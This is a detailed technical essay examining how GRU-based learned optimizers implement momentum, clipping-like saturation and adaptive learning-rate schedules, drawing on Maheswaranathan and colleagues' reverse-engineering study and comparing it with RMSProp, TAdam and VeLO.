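The plus sign inside the brackets should be a minus. At the fixed point with zero gradient, the right-hand side must equal $y^*$, but as printed it equals $y^* + 2By^*$. The preceding equation in the appendix has the minus sign, and so does the linear optimizer in Google's code. The error doesn't affect the result because the next line collects everything that depends on $y^*$ into an unspecified constant.

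### Aggregated momentum

Momentum with several decay rates existed as a hand-written rule before anyone found it in a GRU. Lucas, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Aggregated Momentum*, give each parameter $K$ velocities and move it by their average:

$$v_i' = \beta_i v_i - g, \qquad \Delta x = \frac{\gamma}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} v_i'$$

Lucas and colleagues wanted to avoid a trade-off in choosing a single decay rate $\beta$. A value close to 1 lets velocity build up along directions where the gradient is small but steady. In steep directions, however, it makes the parameter overshoot the minimum and oscillate. Velocities with different decay rates can correct for each other. After an overshoot, the velocity with $\beta = 0.999$ still points away from the minimum, but the one with $\beta = 0.9$ has already reversed and slows the parameter down. Lucas and colleagues recommend default decay rates of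 0, 0.9 and 0.99, for which the velocities under a constant gradient grow to 1, 10 and 100 times the gradient.

An autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its input, reached a test error of 2.96 on MNIST digits when trained with aggregated momentum, compared with 3.45 for classical momentum and 3.72 for Adam. So there is a practical reason for a learned optimizer to use several decay rates, particularly if it has to handle both steep and flat directions.

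The linearized GRU corresponds to a more general version by Lucas and colleagues, in which each velocity has its own learning rate. They use it to recover Nesterov momentum, which evaluates the gradient at the point the velocity is carrying the parameter toward. After a change of variables, Nesterov momentum with learning rate $\gamma$ consists of two modes. The first has decay rate $\beta$ and learning rate $\beta\gamma$. The second has decay rate 0 and learning rate $\gamma$, so it is a gradient descent step.

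Finding one slow mode in a GRU therefore doesn't show whether the optimizer is closer to classical or Nesterov momentum. The GRU's other modes forget quickly, and together they act almost like a gradient descent step added to the velocity. If their learning rates add up to roughly that of the slow mode, the optimizer is closer to Nesterov momentum.

Hand-written optimizers still use more than one memory length. AdEMAMix, a variant of Adam included in NVIDIA's *scalar optimizers*, keeps both a fast and a slow running average of the gradient.

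### Results on the four tasks

The 2020 workshop version of *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* mainly used GRUs with 256 units, so each linearized optimizer had 256 modes. The researchers saw similar mechanisms in GRUs with 64 and 128 units.

On linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, the optimizer state always ended at the same fixed point. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran each optimizer on many test problems and found that the variance of the states across all parameters and problems fell to zero during the run. The fixed point at zero gradient is therefore the right place to linearize for the end of a run, when gradients are small. It is a less obvious choice for the beginning, when the state can be far from that point.

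Around the fixed point, the slow motion followed a roughly straight line. The researchers moved the state along this line and plotted the update function at several positions. The curve shifted up or down, as the curve for hand-written momentum does when its velocity changes. They computed these curves with the full GRU, so the shift is evidence about the network itself, not just its linear approximation.

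The direction of momentum was not always the direction in which the state varied most. For linear regression, the researchers showed momentum using the second and fourth principal components of the states, which are the directions with the second and fourth largest variance. A plot of only the first two components could have missed it.

The eigenvalues showed that only one or two of the 256 possible modes were responsible. The workshop version describes a single dominant mode on each of these tasks, while the published appendix describes one or two. The plots show learning rates only as colors, so a reader can't tell how much a second mode contributes.

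On MNIST, the states instead ended at different points along a line of fixed points, so their variance did not fall to zero. The network seems to use this line to adapt its learning rate. Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the Jacobian at one of these points and found similar eigenvalues at others. Several modes had large learning rates. Moving the state along the first mode changed the slope of the update function, while moving it along the second and later modes shifted the curve vertically. The researchers interpret this as momentum with several decay rates.

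That interpretation fits the plots, but the evidence is weaker than for the other tasks. The researchers don't report how much worse the MNIST optimizer would perform without one of these modes, so some of the vertical shifts might make little difference to training. The plots also don't show why MNIST needs more modes. The damping argument for aggregated momentum may explain this, since the digit classifier's loss has steep and flat directions, but the MNIST optimizer also differs from the others in having many fixed points.

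### An optimizer that recovered momentum

The best evidence comes from a fifth network, a GRU that Maheswaranathan and colleagues obtained while training optimizers for linear regression. It performed about as well as tuned momentum and slightly worse than the linear-regression optimizer in their main results. They analyzed it separately because it was so simple.

Nearly all the variation in the learned optimizer's state lay along a single direction. The states of all five parameters converged to the same fixed point. Moving the state along the main direction shifted the update function vertically, as changing the velocity does in momentum. One eigenvalue of the Jacobian lay apart from the rest, and its mode also had a large learning rate.

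The researchers then compared that mode with hand-written momentum. Its decay rate and learning rate matched the best settings from their hyperparameter search, and they report that theory gives the same optimum. For a single quadratic whose curvature ranges from $\mu$ to $L$, a standard result says that momentum eventually converges fastest with

$$\alpha = \frac{4}{(\sqrt{L}+\sqrt{\mu})^2}, \qquad \beta = \left(\frac{\sqrt{L}-\sqrt{\mu}}{\sqrt{L}+\sqrt{\mu}}\right)^2$$

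The best $\beta$ is about 0.67 when the steepest direction has 100 times the curvature of the flattest, and about 0.88 when it has 1,000 times. The regression problems were random, so any fixed pair of settings had to be a compromise between them. Meta-training found the same compromise as the direct search.

Finally, the researchers discarded all the other modes and ran the remaining one as an optimizer, which behaved almost exactly like the full GRU. This is a much stronger test than finding a suggestive eigenvalue. A mode can look important in the Jacobian even if the state is usually too far from the point of linearization for the approximation to hold, but then the reduced optimizer would have behaved differently from the GRU.

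They also followed the modes through meta-training. In their plots, the leading mode's decay rate lies between 0.75 and 1 and its learning rate between 0 and 4. By the end of meta-training, both matched their theoretical optima.

A short calculation shows where the decay rate would be expected to start. In a GRU without bias terms, $h = 0$ is a fixed point at zero gradient. Both gates equal 0.5 there, so the GRU equations give

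$$J = 0.5\,I + 0.25\,U$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. Common random initializations give $U$ eigenvalues of size up to about 1, so the eigenvalues of $J$ lie within about 0.25 of 0.5. The slowest mode of an untrained GRU therefore has a decay rate of about 0.75, or a time constant of 3.5 steps. Any much longer memory has to come from meta-training. The learning rates also have to grow during meta-training, because the readout weights in Google's code start at zero, which makes every $\alpha_a$ zero.

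With further meta-training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum. One real mode can't explain that improvement, because it is classical momentum apart from a possible initial velocity, and the researchers had already tuned classical momentum thoroughly. The improvement must therefore come mainly from additional modes or nonlinear behavior. So the clearest example of momentum in a learned optimizer is a network that had not yet learned whatever gives the better ones their advantage. It is also a single network on the task with the simplest loss surface, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't say how often meta-training produces one like it.

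### Does linearization guarantee momentum?

The derivation gives a sum of momentum rules for almost any GRU, even one with random weights, so a skeptic could say that the analysis was bound to find momentum. Every GRU, trained or not, has a fixed point at zero gradient. Its state stays in a box with every entry between −1 and 1, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from such a box into itself leaves at least one point unchanged. The GRU is smooth, so it has a linear approximation at that point. The derivation also needs the matrix in that approximation to have a full set of eigenvectors, which almost every matrix has, and the readout to be linear, which it is.

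Linearizing an optimizer can be misleading, as Adam shows. Adam's resting state is $m = s = 0$. If we ignore the correction for starting at zero and linearize there, the running average of squared gradients drops out because it changes only with the square of the gradient. This leaves momentum with a decay rate of $\beta_1$ and a learning rate of $\alpha(1-\beta_1)/\epsilon$, which is 10,000 at the usual settings of $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The approximation holds only for gradients far smaller than $10^{-8}$. Someone who examined only this linearization would mistake Adam for momentum with an absurdly large learning rate and miss its most important feature, the division by the size of recent gradients.

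Maheswaranathan and colleagues showed that a learned optimizer can be rewritten as momentum near a stable fixed point. They would have obtained the same equations from a network that optimizes badly, so the momentum form alone doesn't show what the optimizer learned from meta-training.

The equations do not determine the decay rates or learning rates. All the eigenvalues could have been close to zero, making the optimizer almost identical to gradient descent. The slow modes could have been unable to receive the gradient or affect the parameter, or the main modes could have oscillated or had negative learning rates. Instead, the researchers found one or two dominant modes on three tasks and several on MNIST. In the optimizer that recovered momentum, the main mode's decay rate and learning rate also agreed with an optimum they had found independently. Random weights would be very unlikely to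 produce that agreement.

This evidence depends on the GRU receiving only the raw gradient. Some learned optimizers receive running averages as inputs, including OPEN and the designs described in the *Background* section of PyLO, a PyTorch library of learned optimizers. Finding a slow mode in one of these would show little, although how the network uses that mode could still be informative.

The linear approximation also describes real optimization runs only if the state stays close enough to the fixed point, which has to be checked empirically. The approximation breaks down for Adam at ordinary gradient sizes, but it holds for the GRU that recovered momentum, since that optimizer's main mode alone reproduced its behavior. For the four main optimizers, the researchers support the momentum claim with eigenvalues and shifted update functions. This evidence is weaker because it doesn't show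 how much of the performance the linear part accounts for.

The same test would work for those optimizers. RENN includes a component-wise recurrent optimizer, a linear one and one with aggregated momentum, and a function that runs any of them on a set of problems and returns the losses. A researcher could linearize the MNIST optimizer, run the linear version on the same problems as the full GRU, and remove modes one at a time to see which affect the loss. The result would still depend on the inner problem, because each step changes the next gradient. *A Closer Look at Learned Optimization* therefore studies stability through the eigenvalues of the whole training process.

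## How gradient clipping appears in a learned optimizer

Momentum shifts an optimizer's update function up or down, while clipping flattens its ends. Flat ends on a learned update function therefore suggest clipping, but they affect an optimization run only if some gradients are large enough to reach them. For each task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the update function in the optimizer's initial state with the distribution of gradients the optimizer received during its runs.

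### Where the gradients fall on the curve

On linear regression, almost all gradients fell on the straight part of the curve, so the optimizer barely clipped anything. On Rosenbrock, a small but real share reached the part where the curve flattens. The sizes of the gradients differed enormously between tasks:

| Task | Gradients shown in the plot | Update function |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | up to about 5 in size | nearly straight |
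| Rosenbrock | up to about 1,000 | straight in the middle, flat at the ends |
| Two moons | up to about 0.05 | flattens for large gradients |
| MNIST | up to about 0.01 | turns back for large gradients |

The researchers plot the distributions without giving percentages, so it is hard to tell how often the Rosenbrock optimizer saturated. They say little about the two moons optimizer, but its plot shows the curve for gradients up to about 0.1, while the distribution extends only about half that far. This suggests that few gradients reached the outer half of the curve.

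They suggest that the Rosenbrock optimizer clips because of the curved valley. Clipping would let it use a large learning rate on the valley floor without diverging when a step happens to land on a wall. The derivative with respect to $x$ shows how abruptly the gradient changes:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x} = -2(1-x) - 400\,x\,(y-x^2)$$

The derivative with respect to $x$ is $-2$ at the origin, on the valley floor, and 1,351 at $(1.5, 0)$, on a wall. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent would move $x$ by only 0.02 from the origin but by 13.5 from the wall, to about $-12$. The derivative there is about $-671{,}000$, so the next step would be far larger. Clipping each derivative at 10 would limit the step in $x$ at the wall to 0.1 and leave the step at the origin unchanged.

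The explanation is plausible, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues offer it only as a possibility. One could test it by replacing the flat ends with straight lines and running the Rosenbrock optimizer again. If the explanation is right, some of the runs should diverge.

### Saturation comes with the GRU

Every GRU with a linear readout has these flat ends, so they alone are not evidence of anything learned. In the last GRU equation, each entry of the new state is a weighted average of the old entry and the candidate, and $\tanh$ keeps the candidate between −1 and 1. If the old entry lies in that range, the new one does too. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020) prove this for any input in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*. The size of the step therefore can't exceed the sum of the absolute values of the readout weights.

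The bias and scaling constant in Google's readout change this limit but don't remove it. The initial state is a trainable parameter in Google's *Source code for renn.rnn.cells* (2020), so meta-training could place it outside the range the argument assumes. Bonassi and colleagues show that, with bounded inputs, the largest entry of such a state shrinks at every step until the whole state is inside the range, which takes a finite number of steps.

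The update function of any GRU flattens at large gradients, in every state and even before training. This doesn't follow from boundedness alone, since a bounded curve could rise and fall forever. If the state is held fixed while the gradient grows, the term containing the gradient comes to dominate the others inside each sigmoid and $\tanh$. Unless an input weight is exactly zero, each gate approaches 0 or 1, and each candidate entry approaches −1 or 1. Each entry of the new state then approaches either its old value or ±1, so the step approaches a constant. A zero input weight changes the constant, but the step still approaches one.

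Meta-training can still set where the flattening starts. Dividing the input weights by ten and multiplying the readout weights by ten preserves the slope at zero gradient, but saturation starts at gradients ten times as large. In the one-unit example, this turns the resting update function $-0.1\tanh(g)$ into $-\tanh(g/10)$. At a gradient of 1, the step grows from 0.076 to 0.0997, almost the 0.1 that a straight line would give. An optimizer with this architecture therefore need not saturate at the gradients it receives, and the linear-regression optimizer hardly saturates.

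The evidence for learned clipping has to come from where the curve bends relative to the size of the gradients. On MNIST, it bends at gradients below 0.01. In Google's code, the input weights start as random numbers with a typical size of 1 or less, which would make the curve almost straight over that range. Some of the weights probably had to grow to several dozen during meta-training. Users of the package can also multiply the gradients by a constant before they enter the network, which would move the bend without any training, but the paper's appendix mentions no such rescaling.

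The Rosenbrock result is weaker evidence in this respect. Gradients in the hundreds would saturate a GRU with those starting weights, so flat ends can appear at that distance without training. Meta-training may have kept them because they help, or because a wider linear range would need larger readout weights, which the weight penalty discourages.

### How this differs from hand-written clipping

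*ClipUp* (2020) distinguishes clipping by value, which limits each component of the gradient separately, from clipping by norm. *Adafactor* (2018) describes clipping by norm as scaling down the whole gradient so that its length never exceeds a threshold, which preserves its direction. The learned optimizers can't clip by norm, because each copy of the GRU receives only one component. Clipping by value can change the step's direction. At $(1.5, 0)$ the Rosenbrock gradient is $(1351, -450)$, and limiting each component to 10 gives $(10, -10)$, which changes the step's direction by about 27 degrees.

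The GRU's limit also applies to the whole step, including momentum's contribution. If a hand-written rule clips the gradient and then applies momentum with $\beta = 0.9$, a long run of clipped gradients can still produce a step ten times as large as a single clipped gradient would. *ClipUp* prevents this by clipping the velocity instead of the gradient. *Adafactor* limits the root-mean-square size of the update, because an adaptive learning rate can turn even a clipped gradient into a large step. The GRU's limit is closer to these two methods than to ordinary gradient clipping.

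Another difference is that the bend stays at a fixed gradient size in any given state. Multiplying the MNIST loss by 100 would push many gradients far past it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues suggest that this kind of tuning to one task may make their optimizers generalize less well to others. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) describes a learned optimizer with a built-in clipping rule that avoids the scaling problem. The threshold follows a running average of the squared gradient, and meta-training sets the decay rate of that average and the multiple at which clipping starts. The designers chose a moving threshold because gradient sizes vary across problems, and they report large benefits from learned clipping.

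### The MNIST update function turns back

On MNIST, the step grows with the gradient up to a certain gradient size, then shrinks as the gradient grows further. The researchers found this shape consistently in several optimizers trained from different random seeds, but could not say what purpose it serves, if any. It is an exception to the claim, in a footnote in the main text of *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, that the learned update functions always saturate.

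The MNIST optimizer, at least in its initial state, takes a smaller step when the gradient is very large. Clipping never does this, because a gradient beyond the threshold still leads to the largest step the rule allows.

A GRU can produce this shape with only two units. Suppose both start at zero with their update gates at one half, and give them input weights of 3 and 1 and readout weights of −2 and 1. The update function is then

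$$\Delta x = -\tanh(3g) + 0.5\tanh(g)$$

The step reaches its largest size, about 0.68, at a gradient of 0.57. It falls to 0.61 at a gradient of 1 and 0.52 at a gradient of 2, then approaches 0.5 as the gradient grows further. The step shrinks after its peak because the unit with the larger input weight saturates early, while the other unit's opposing contribution keeps growing a little longer.

The shape could therefore be a by-product. Meta-training affects the curve only where gradients occur, and outside that range the units may add up to almost anything. Agreement between random seeds makes a pure accident less likely, but all the seeds share an architecture and a training recipe, which could favor the same useless shape every time.

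### Is the curve a defense against outliers?

Statisticians use functions of this shape to estimate averages from data with outliers. A robust estimator passes each observation's deviation $r$ from the current estimate through a function $\psi(r)$, which determines how strongly the observation pulls on the estimate. Huber's classic choice is straight up to a threshold and flat beyond it, exactly like clipping by value. In a redescending estimator, $\psi$ returns toward zero, so that very distant observations have almost no influence. One example comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does:

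$$\psi(r) = \frac{(\nu + 1)\,r}{\nu + r^2}$$

The constant $\nu$ controls how strongly the estimator discounts outliers. With $\nu = 1$, the influence is greatest at $r = 1$, and at $r = 10$ it is about a fifth as large.

Ilboudo, Kobayashi and Sugimoto (2020), in *TAdam*, built this idea into Adam. They replaced the running average of the gradient with a weighted average, in which a new gradient gets the weight

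$$\frac{\nu + d}{\nu + D}$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters in a layer. To compute $D$, TAdam takes the squared distance between each parameter's gradient and its running average, divides it by the running average of that parameter's squared gradient, and sums the results over the layer. For a layer with one parameter, take $\nu = 1$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and a running average that starts at zero, and measure the gradient in units of its typical size. A gradient of 1 then moves the average by 0.1, and a gradient of 10 moves it by 0.022, compared with 1 in Adam. When Ilboudo and colleagues added heavy-tailed noise to the data in a regression task, TAdam reached a lower loss than Adam at every noise level.

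The MNIST optimizer may turn back for the same reason, but this is a hypothesis. In its favor, MNIST was the only one of the four tasks with stochastic gradients. A large gradient on MNIST may come only from an unusual sample of images, whereas on Rosenbrock it always means that the loss is steep at that point.

Noise alone would not justify the shape, though. If the true gradient and the noise both follow normal distributions centered on zero, the best estimate of the true gradient is proportional to the observed one, so the curve is a straight line. A curve that turns back at large gradients helps only if those gradients consist mostly of noise. Even then, a flat curve might be good enough. *Efficient learning with robust gradient descent* (2017) limits the influence of unusual examples with an S-shaped $\psi$ and still gets lower and less variable error than ordinary gradient descent.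 The GRU also differs from TAdam, which compares each gradient with recent ones and uses one weight for a whole layer. The MNIST curve shows a single parameter's response in the initial state, before there is any gradient history.

Taking smaller steps for the largest gradients could instead be a way to slow updates to bias parameters, which would be useful even if the gradients contained no noise. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that biases on MNIST had larger gradients than other parameters and ended up with lower learning rates. The GRU receives no input identifying which parameters are biases, so at the first step it can distinguish them only by gradient size.

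Researchers could first test the outlier hypothesis without changing the optimizer, by comparing each stochastic gradient with the full-dataset gradient at the same parameter values. If the hypothesis is right, stochastic gradients beyond the turning point should be poor estimates of the full-dataset gradient.

Replacing the curve with a monotonic one would test whether the turn matters. Beyond the turning point, the modified optimizer would keep taking the largest step instead of a smaller one, while its state still received the true gradient. The test would compare the two versions' average loss over 200 steps on the same MNIST problems. Clipping the gradient before it enters the GRU would be simpler, but it would also change what the state stores. Testing that version too would separate the effect on the immediate step from the effect on memory.

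If the modified optimizer performed equally well, the turn would probably be a by-product. If it performed worse, the researchers could repeat the comparison with full-dataset gradients. Under the outlier hypothesis, the modification should then do little harm, because these gradients have no sampling noise. If the turn instead holds back the biases, the modification should still hurt performance.

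## How the learning rate changes: adaptation, schedules and differences between layers

The effective learning rate of a learned optimizer depends only on the optimizer state, so other factors can affect it only by changing that state. *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms* describes learning rates that vary with recent gradients, elapsed time, and the parameter's layer and type.

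Elapsed time can itself affect the learning rate, because the GRU's state can keep changing while the gradient is zero. The copies of the GRU are identical and receive only gradients, so any difference in learning rate between layers must come from differences in their gradients.

### Fixed points for nonzero gradients

The linear approximation used to explain momentum can't capture a changing learning rate. In that approximation, the gradient's effect on the next step is $w^\top b\,g$ in every state, so the slope of the update function is constant. Maheswaranathan and colleagues had to look at the full GRU away from its resting state to see the slope change.

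They held the gradient at a nonzero value $g^*$, searched for a fixed point, and repeated this over the range of gradients that occur on each task. On linear regression, Rosenbrock and two moons, they found one fixed point for each value. All were attractors, so if the gradient stayed at $g^*$, the state would settle at the matching point. In a two-dimensional projection of the state space, the points form an S-shaped curve. The fixed points for small gradients, including the resting state, lie in the middle of the S, and those for large positive and large negative gradients lie along opposite tails.

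The GRU equations suggest where the shape comes from. At a fixed point the old and new states are equal, so the update gate drops out of the last equation and leaves

$$h^* = \tanh\big(W g^* + U(r \odot h^*)\big)$$

When $g^*$ is very large, the first term dominates, and each entry of $h^*$ approaches 1 or −1 depending on the sign of its input weight. The two ends of the curve therefore approach opposite corners of the box that contains the state. Near the resting state, where the linear approximation holds, a steady gradient builds up most along the slow modes, as it does in momentum, so the middle of the curve runs mostly along the slow momentum mode. If the corners lie in a different direction, the curve bends on both sides of the resting state, forming an S.

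The tails are far from the region the momentum analysis covered. In the *Appendix for Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, the axes of the momentum plots extend to about 1 in each direction, and those of the S-curve plots extend to about 15. For comparison, in a GRU with 256 units, the corners of the box are a distance of 16 from its center.

Maheswaranathan and colleagues then computed update functions at points along the curve. The functions became flatter toward both tails, so the effective learning rate was lower in states reached after large gradients. On each task, the learned optimizer's lowest learning rates roughly matched the best learning rate for hand-written momentum. The researchers attribute this to momentum having a single learning rate for the whole run, which must be low enough to handle an occasional large gradient, while the learned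 optimizer can use a higher one when gradients are small. They presume this accounts for part of the learned optimizers' advantage but didn't measure how much.

A GRU easily acquires a lower learning rate in the tails. There, the old state already pushes many units onto the flat part of $\tanh$, so the next gradient changes them less. The one-unit example has the same property without any meta-training. The size of the drop in learning rate and the gradient sizes at which it occurs are more informative, because they depend on the weights.

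### How this differs from RMSProp

RMSProp also lowers the learning rate after large gradients. Suppose the gradient has had a size of 1 for a long time, then jumps to 10 and stays there. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a negligible $\epsilon$, RMSProp's effective learning rate falls from $1.05\alpha$ to $0.32\alpha$ after one step and $0.20\alpha$ after three, and it approaches $0.105\alpha$. In the learned optimizer, the state moves after the jump toward a different fixed point, farther out along the tail, and the learning rate falls as it moves. How quickly the rate falls depends on the Jacobian in that region, which meta-training can adjust.

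RMSProp squares the gradient before averaging, which removes its sign, so gradients that alternate between 1 and −1 have the same effect on its learning rate as a constant gradient of 1. The learned optimizer's state responds to the signed gradient. In the linear approximation, a constant gradient of 1 moves the state 10 units along a mode with an eigenvalue of 0.9 (taking $\ell_a^\top b = 1$), while an alternating gradient moves it only $1/(1+0.9)$, or about 0.53, to either side. The state then stays near the middle of the S, where the learning rate is high. Maheswaranathan and colleagues describe the adaptation as a response to large gradients over several consecutive steps. The adaptation may be weak when a parameter keeps overshooting a minimum, because the gradient then changes sign at every step, even though a lower learning rate would help there.

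RMSProp also has a different range of learning rates. Under a steady gradient, its learning rate is inversely proportional to the gradient's size, with no lower limit. The S-curve, like the learned clipping, is tied to particular gradient sizes, so a loss on a much larger scale could leave the state in the tails for most of the run.

When the gradients fall to zero, RMSProp's running average shrinks by 10% per step, and its learning rate grows by about 5% per step until $\epsilon$ limits it. The learned optimizer instead returns to its resting state and to a moderate learning rate tuned by meta-training.

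RMSProp's running average affects only the slope of the update function, and Adam keeps its velocity in a separate variable. On the S-curve, the same displacement determines both the velocity and the slope. A long series of positive gradients builds up velocity and also flattens the update function, so a parameter moving fast in one direction responds less to new gradients.

### A line of fixed points on MNIST

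The MNIST optimizer has a line of fixed points even at zero gradient, and the effective learning rate changes greatly from one end of the line to the other.

The step at each of these points must be close to zero, as at any resting state, so the readout must give nearly the same output all along the line. In the sentiment networks, the line was instead roughly parallel to the readout weights, because the position on the line was the answer the network had to output. On MNIST, the position stores a setting that affects how the optimizer responds to later gradients.

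The eigenvalue along the line is close to 1, so the MNIST optimizer can keep a different learning rate for each parameter for the rest of the run, long after the gradients that produced it. On the other three tasks, a low learning rate disappears when the gradients become small and the state returns to rest. AdaGrad, a hand-written rule that divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, has a permanent memory, but its learning rate can only fall. The MNIST optimizer's learning rate can in principle also rise, because its state can move either way along the line.

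Maheswaranathan and colleagues don't show which gradients move the state along the line. To first order, a gradient $g$ moves it by $\ell_a^\top b\,g$, where $a$ is the mode along the line, so positive and negative gradients move it in opposite directions. If the line stores the typical size of the gradients, positive and negative gradients would have to move the state in the same direction, which only the nonlinear terms can do. One could test this by placing the state on the line, giving the GRU one positive or negative gradient of a given size, and recording where the state settles, much as the sentiment study recorded the effects of individual words.

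### Schedules from the motion of the state

A learning-rate schedule depends on the step number, which the GRU doesn't receive. The optimizer can still have one if its initial state is away from the resting state. With the gradient at zero, the state then relaxes step by step,

$$h_{k+1} = F(h_k, 0)$$

and the position along this path works as a clock. Maheswaranathan and colleagues ran the optimizers this way and computed the effective learning rate at each step. The path lay in directions orthogonal to the readout weights, so the relaxation changed the learning rate without moving the parameter.

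Such a clock would be nearly invisible in the momentum analysis, where a mode that the readout ignores has a learning rate of zero. The mode can still change the slope of the update function through the nonlinear terms. If the initial state is close enough to the resting state for the slope to vary linearly with the state, the schedule has the form

$$\alpha_k \approx \alpha_0 + \sum_a \kappa_a \lambda_a^k$$

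Here $\alpha_0$ is the learning rate at rest, and $\kappa_a$ combines how far the state starts along mode $a$ with how strongly that mode affects the slope. A single mode with an eigenvalue between 0 and 1 can only make the learning rate rise steadily or fall steadily. A warm-up followed by a decay needs at least two, for example

$$\alpha_k = 1 + 5 \times 0.98^k - 5.5 \times 0.8^k$$

The learning rate starts at 0.5, peaks at about 4.5 after 12 steps, then falls to 2.8 by step 50 and 1.1 by step 200. The fast mode produces the warm-up, and the slow mode produces the decay.

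The learned optimizers had a clear schedule on only two of the four tasks, linear regression and MNIST. On both, the learning rate rose and then fell. The researchers don't explain why there was no clear schedule on Rosenbrock and two moons.

*What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?* (2026) reports that effective hand-designed schedules in current practice have the same two phases and often end near zero. Very little is known about which exact shape is best, and on the workloads in that study, the best shape depended strongly on the amount of weight decay, which continually shrinks the model's parameters. The learned schedules broadly agree with practice, but there is no established ideal curve to compare them with. They also need not end near zero, because they approach whatever learning rate the resting state has.

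The measurement isolates the effect of time by removing the gradients, but in a real run each gradient also moves the state. On linear regression, the two effects oppose each other late in a run: smaller gradients bring the state back from the tails of the S, which raises the learning rate, while the schedule lowers it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues plot each effect separately, so their results don't show which is larger in an actual run. Recording the learning rates of many parameters during normal runs would help determine this. If time is the main cause, the learning rates at a given step should be similar across parameters and problems, whatever their gradients have been.

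### After step 200

The meta-training objective covers only the first 200 steps. Maheswaranathan and colleagues report no runs longer than that, and their plots of the schedules also end at step 200, so they didn't test what happens to the clock afterwards.

On linear regression, the learning rate probably stops changing once the state reaches its single attractor, unless new gradients disturb the state. In the two-mode example, the learning rate would be 1.09 at step 200 and 1.00 at step 400. With a slower mode, such as one with an eigenvalue of 0.999, most of the initial displacement would remain at step 200, and the learning rate would keep changing for thousands of steps that meta-training never evaluated. The risk of such untested changes is greater on MNIST, because its fixed points are only approximate and the state may drift slowly along the line.

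In a shorter run, such as one stopped after 50 steps, the learning rate may still be high at the end, because the clock counts steps from the start, not steps remaining.

Later learned optimizers avoid this by taking their progress through training as an input. *VeLO* (2022) describes a general-purpose learned optimizer of the same name, meta-trained on a much larger collection of tasks. One of its inputs is the fraction of the training run completed, so the user has to choose the run's length in advance. When its designers trained two small image classifiers in runs of various lengths, from 1,000 to 10,000 steps, the loss dropped sharply just before the end of each run.

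VeLO works badly when run past the planned number of steps. Its designers split 20,000 steps of training into two consecutive runs on each of 620 tasks and compared four ways of starting the second run. Continuing with the step number exceeding the planned total gave the worst final loss in 52% of the experiments. Keeping the optimizer state but changing the planned total to the combined length of both runs gave the best final loss in 49%. VeLO also has trouble with very long runs, even when the planned total is correct. Its meta-training covered runs of up to 20,000 steps at first and up to 200,000 in a final phase. On one task, predicting the energies of crystals, VeLO did much better than the tuned baseline for up to about 150,000 steps, but in runs planned for 200,000 steps or more, its results worsened in absolute terms as well as relative to the baseline.

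The GRU from the 2021 study might not fail in the same way. When VeLO simply continues, it receives an input that never occurred in meta-training. The GRU has no such input, and once its internal schedule has ended, the same gradient has the same effect at step 1,000 as at step 200.

In *Can Learned Optimization Make Reinforcement Learning Less Difficult?*, Goldie, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested other run lengths with OPEN, their optimizer for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Like VeLO, OPEN receives the fraction of training completed. They meta-trained it on simple grid worlds, always with 30 million steps of experience for the agent, and then varied that number. OPEN beat Adam at every length they tried except the shortest, where it didn't beat Adam in two of the environments. A relative clock can therefore transfer to other run lengths, at least in these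 environments, though the result doesn't show how an absolute clock like the GRU's would do.

### Differences between layers and parameter types

The network in the MNIST task has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, each with weights and biases. Maheswaranathan and colleagues averaged the optimizer states over each layer's weights and, separately, over its biases, then tracked these averages during training. The averages started together, separated, and ended in different places. The update functions along these paths showed that biases had much lower effective learning rates than weights. For both weights and biases, later layers had higher learning rates than earlier ones.

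The groups differ greatly in size. The layer sizes and the total of 82,250 parameters imply that the network has only 58 biases and that 77,440 of its weights are in the last layer. The average for one layer's biases therefore covers 10 or 16 parameters per run. With so few biases, their low learning rate may not matter much for performance.

The suspected signal is gradient size. At the start of training, biases had much larger gradients on average than the weights in the later layers. This is plausible for any network of this kind, because a bias acts like a weight whose input is always 1, while many inputs to other weights are smaller or zero. Any optimizer that lowers the learning rate after large gradients, including RMSProp, would therefore give the biases lower learning rates.

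The researchers call these findings "correlative, not causal" and note that the optimizer may be responding to some other factor that varies with depth and parameter type. In this optimizer, though, only the gradients can cause the separation, so the uncertainty is about which property of the gradients matters. It could be their size, their noise or how often they change sign.

An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. One could divide the bias gradients by a constant before they enter the GRU, so that their typical size matches that of the weight gradients in the same layer. If the biases' learning rates then rose to match those of the weights, the optimizer would be using gradient size to set them. If they stayed low, one could restore the original sizes and randomize the signs, which would change how consistently the gradients point in one direction.

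Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that the line of fixed points keeps the groups apart. This would explain why only MNIST, of the four tasks, has both features. Two moons also involves training a multilayer neural network, but its optimizer has a single resting state, so any differences between layers would fade once the gradients became small.

### Do later learned optimizers behave the same way?

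The analyses of VeLO and OPEN record what the optimizers do during training. Neither analysis includes a search for fixed points, so they can't confirm or refute the S-curve, and neither separates the response to recent gradients from the effect of time.

"VeLO: Training Versatile Learned Optimizers by Scaling Up" reports that VeLO's steps grew rapidly at first and then shrank gradually when it trained a small fully connected network, a convolutional network and a Transformer. The paper stresses that nobody programmed this pattern into VeLO. The pattern resembles the schedules on linear regression and MNIST, but VeLO receives its progress through training as an input, so it doesn't need an internal clock. Step size is also a less specific measure than the effective learning rate. It includes the gradient's size and the stored momentum, so steps can shrink simply because the gradients do.

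VeLO's step sizes differed by up to six orders of magnitude between the parameter groups of a single model, a wider range than any hand-designed optimizer in the comparison produced. VeLO therefore treats parts of a network differently, as the MNIST optimizer does. But its designers don't report that biases or early layers consistently get smaller steps, so that part of the MNIST pattern is unconfirmed for VeLO.

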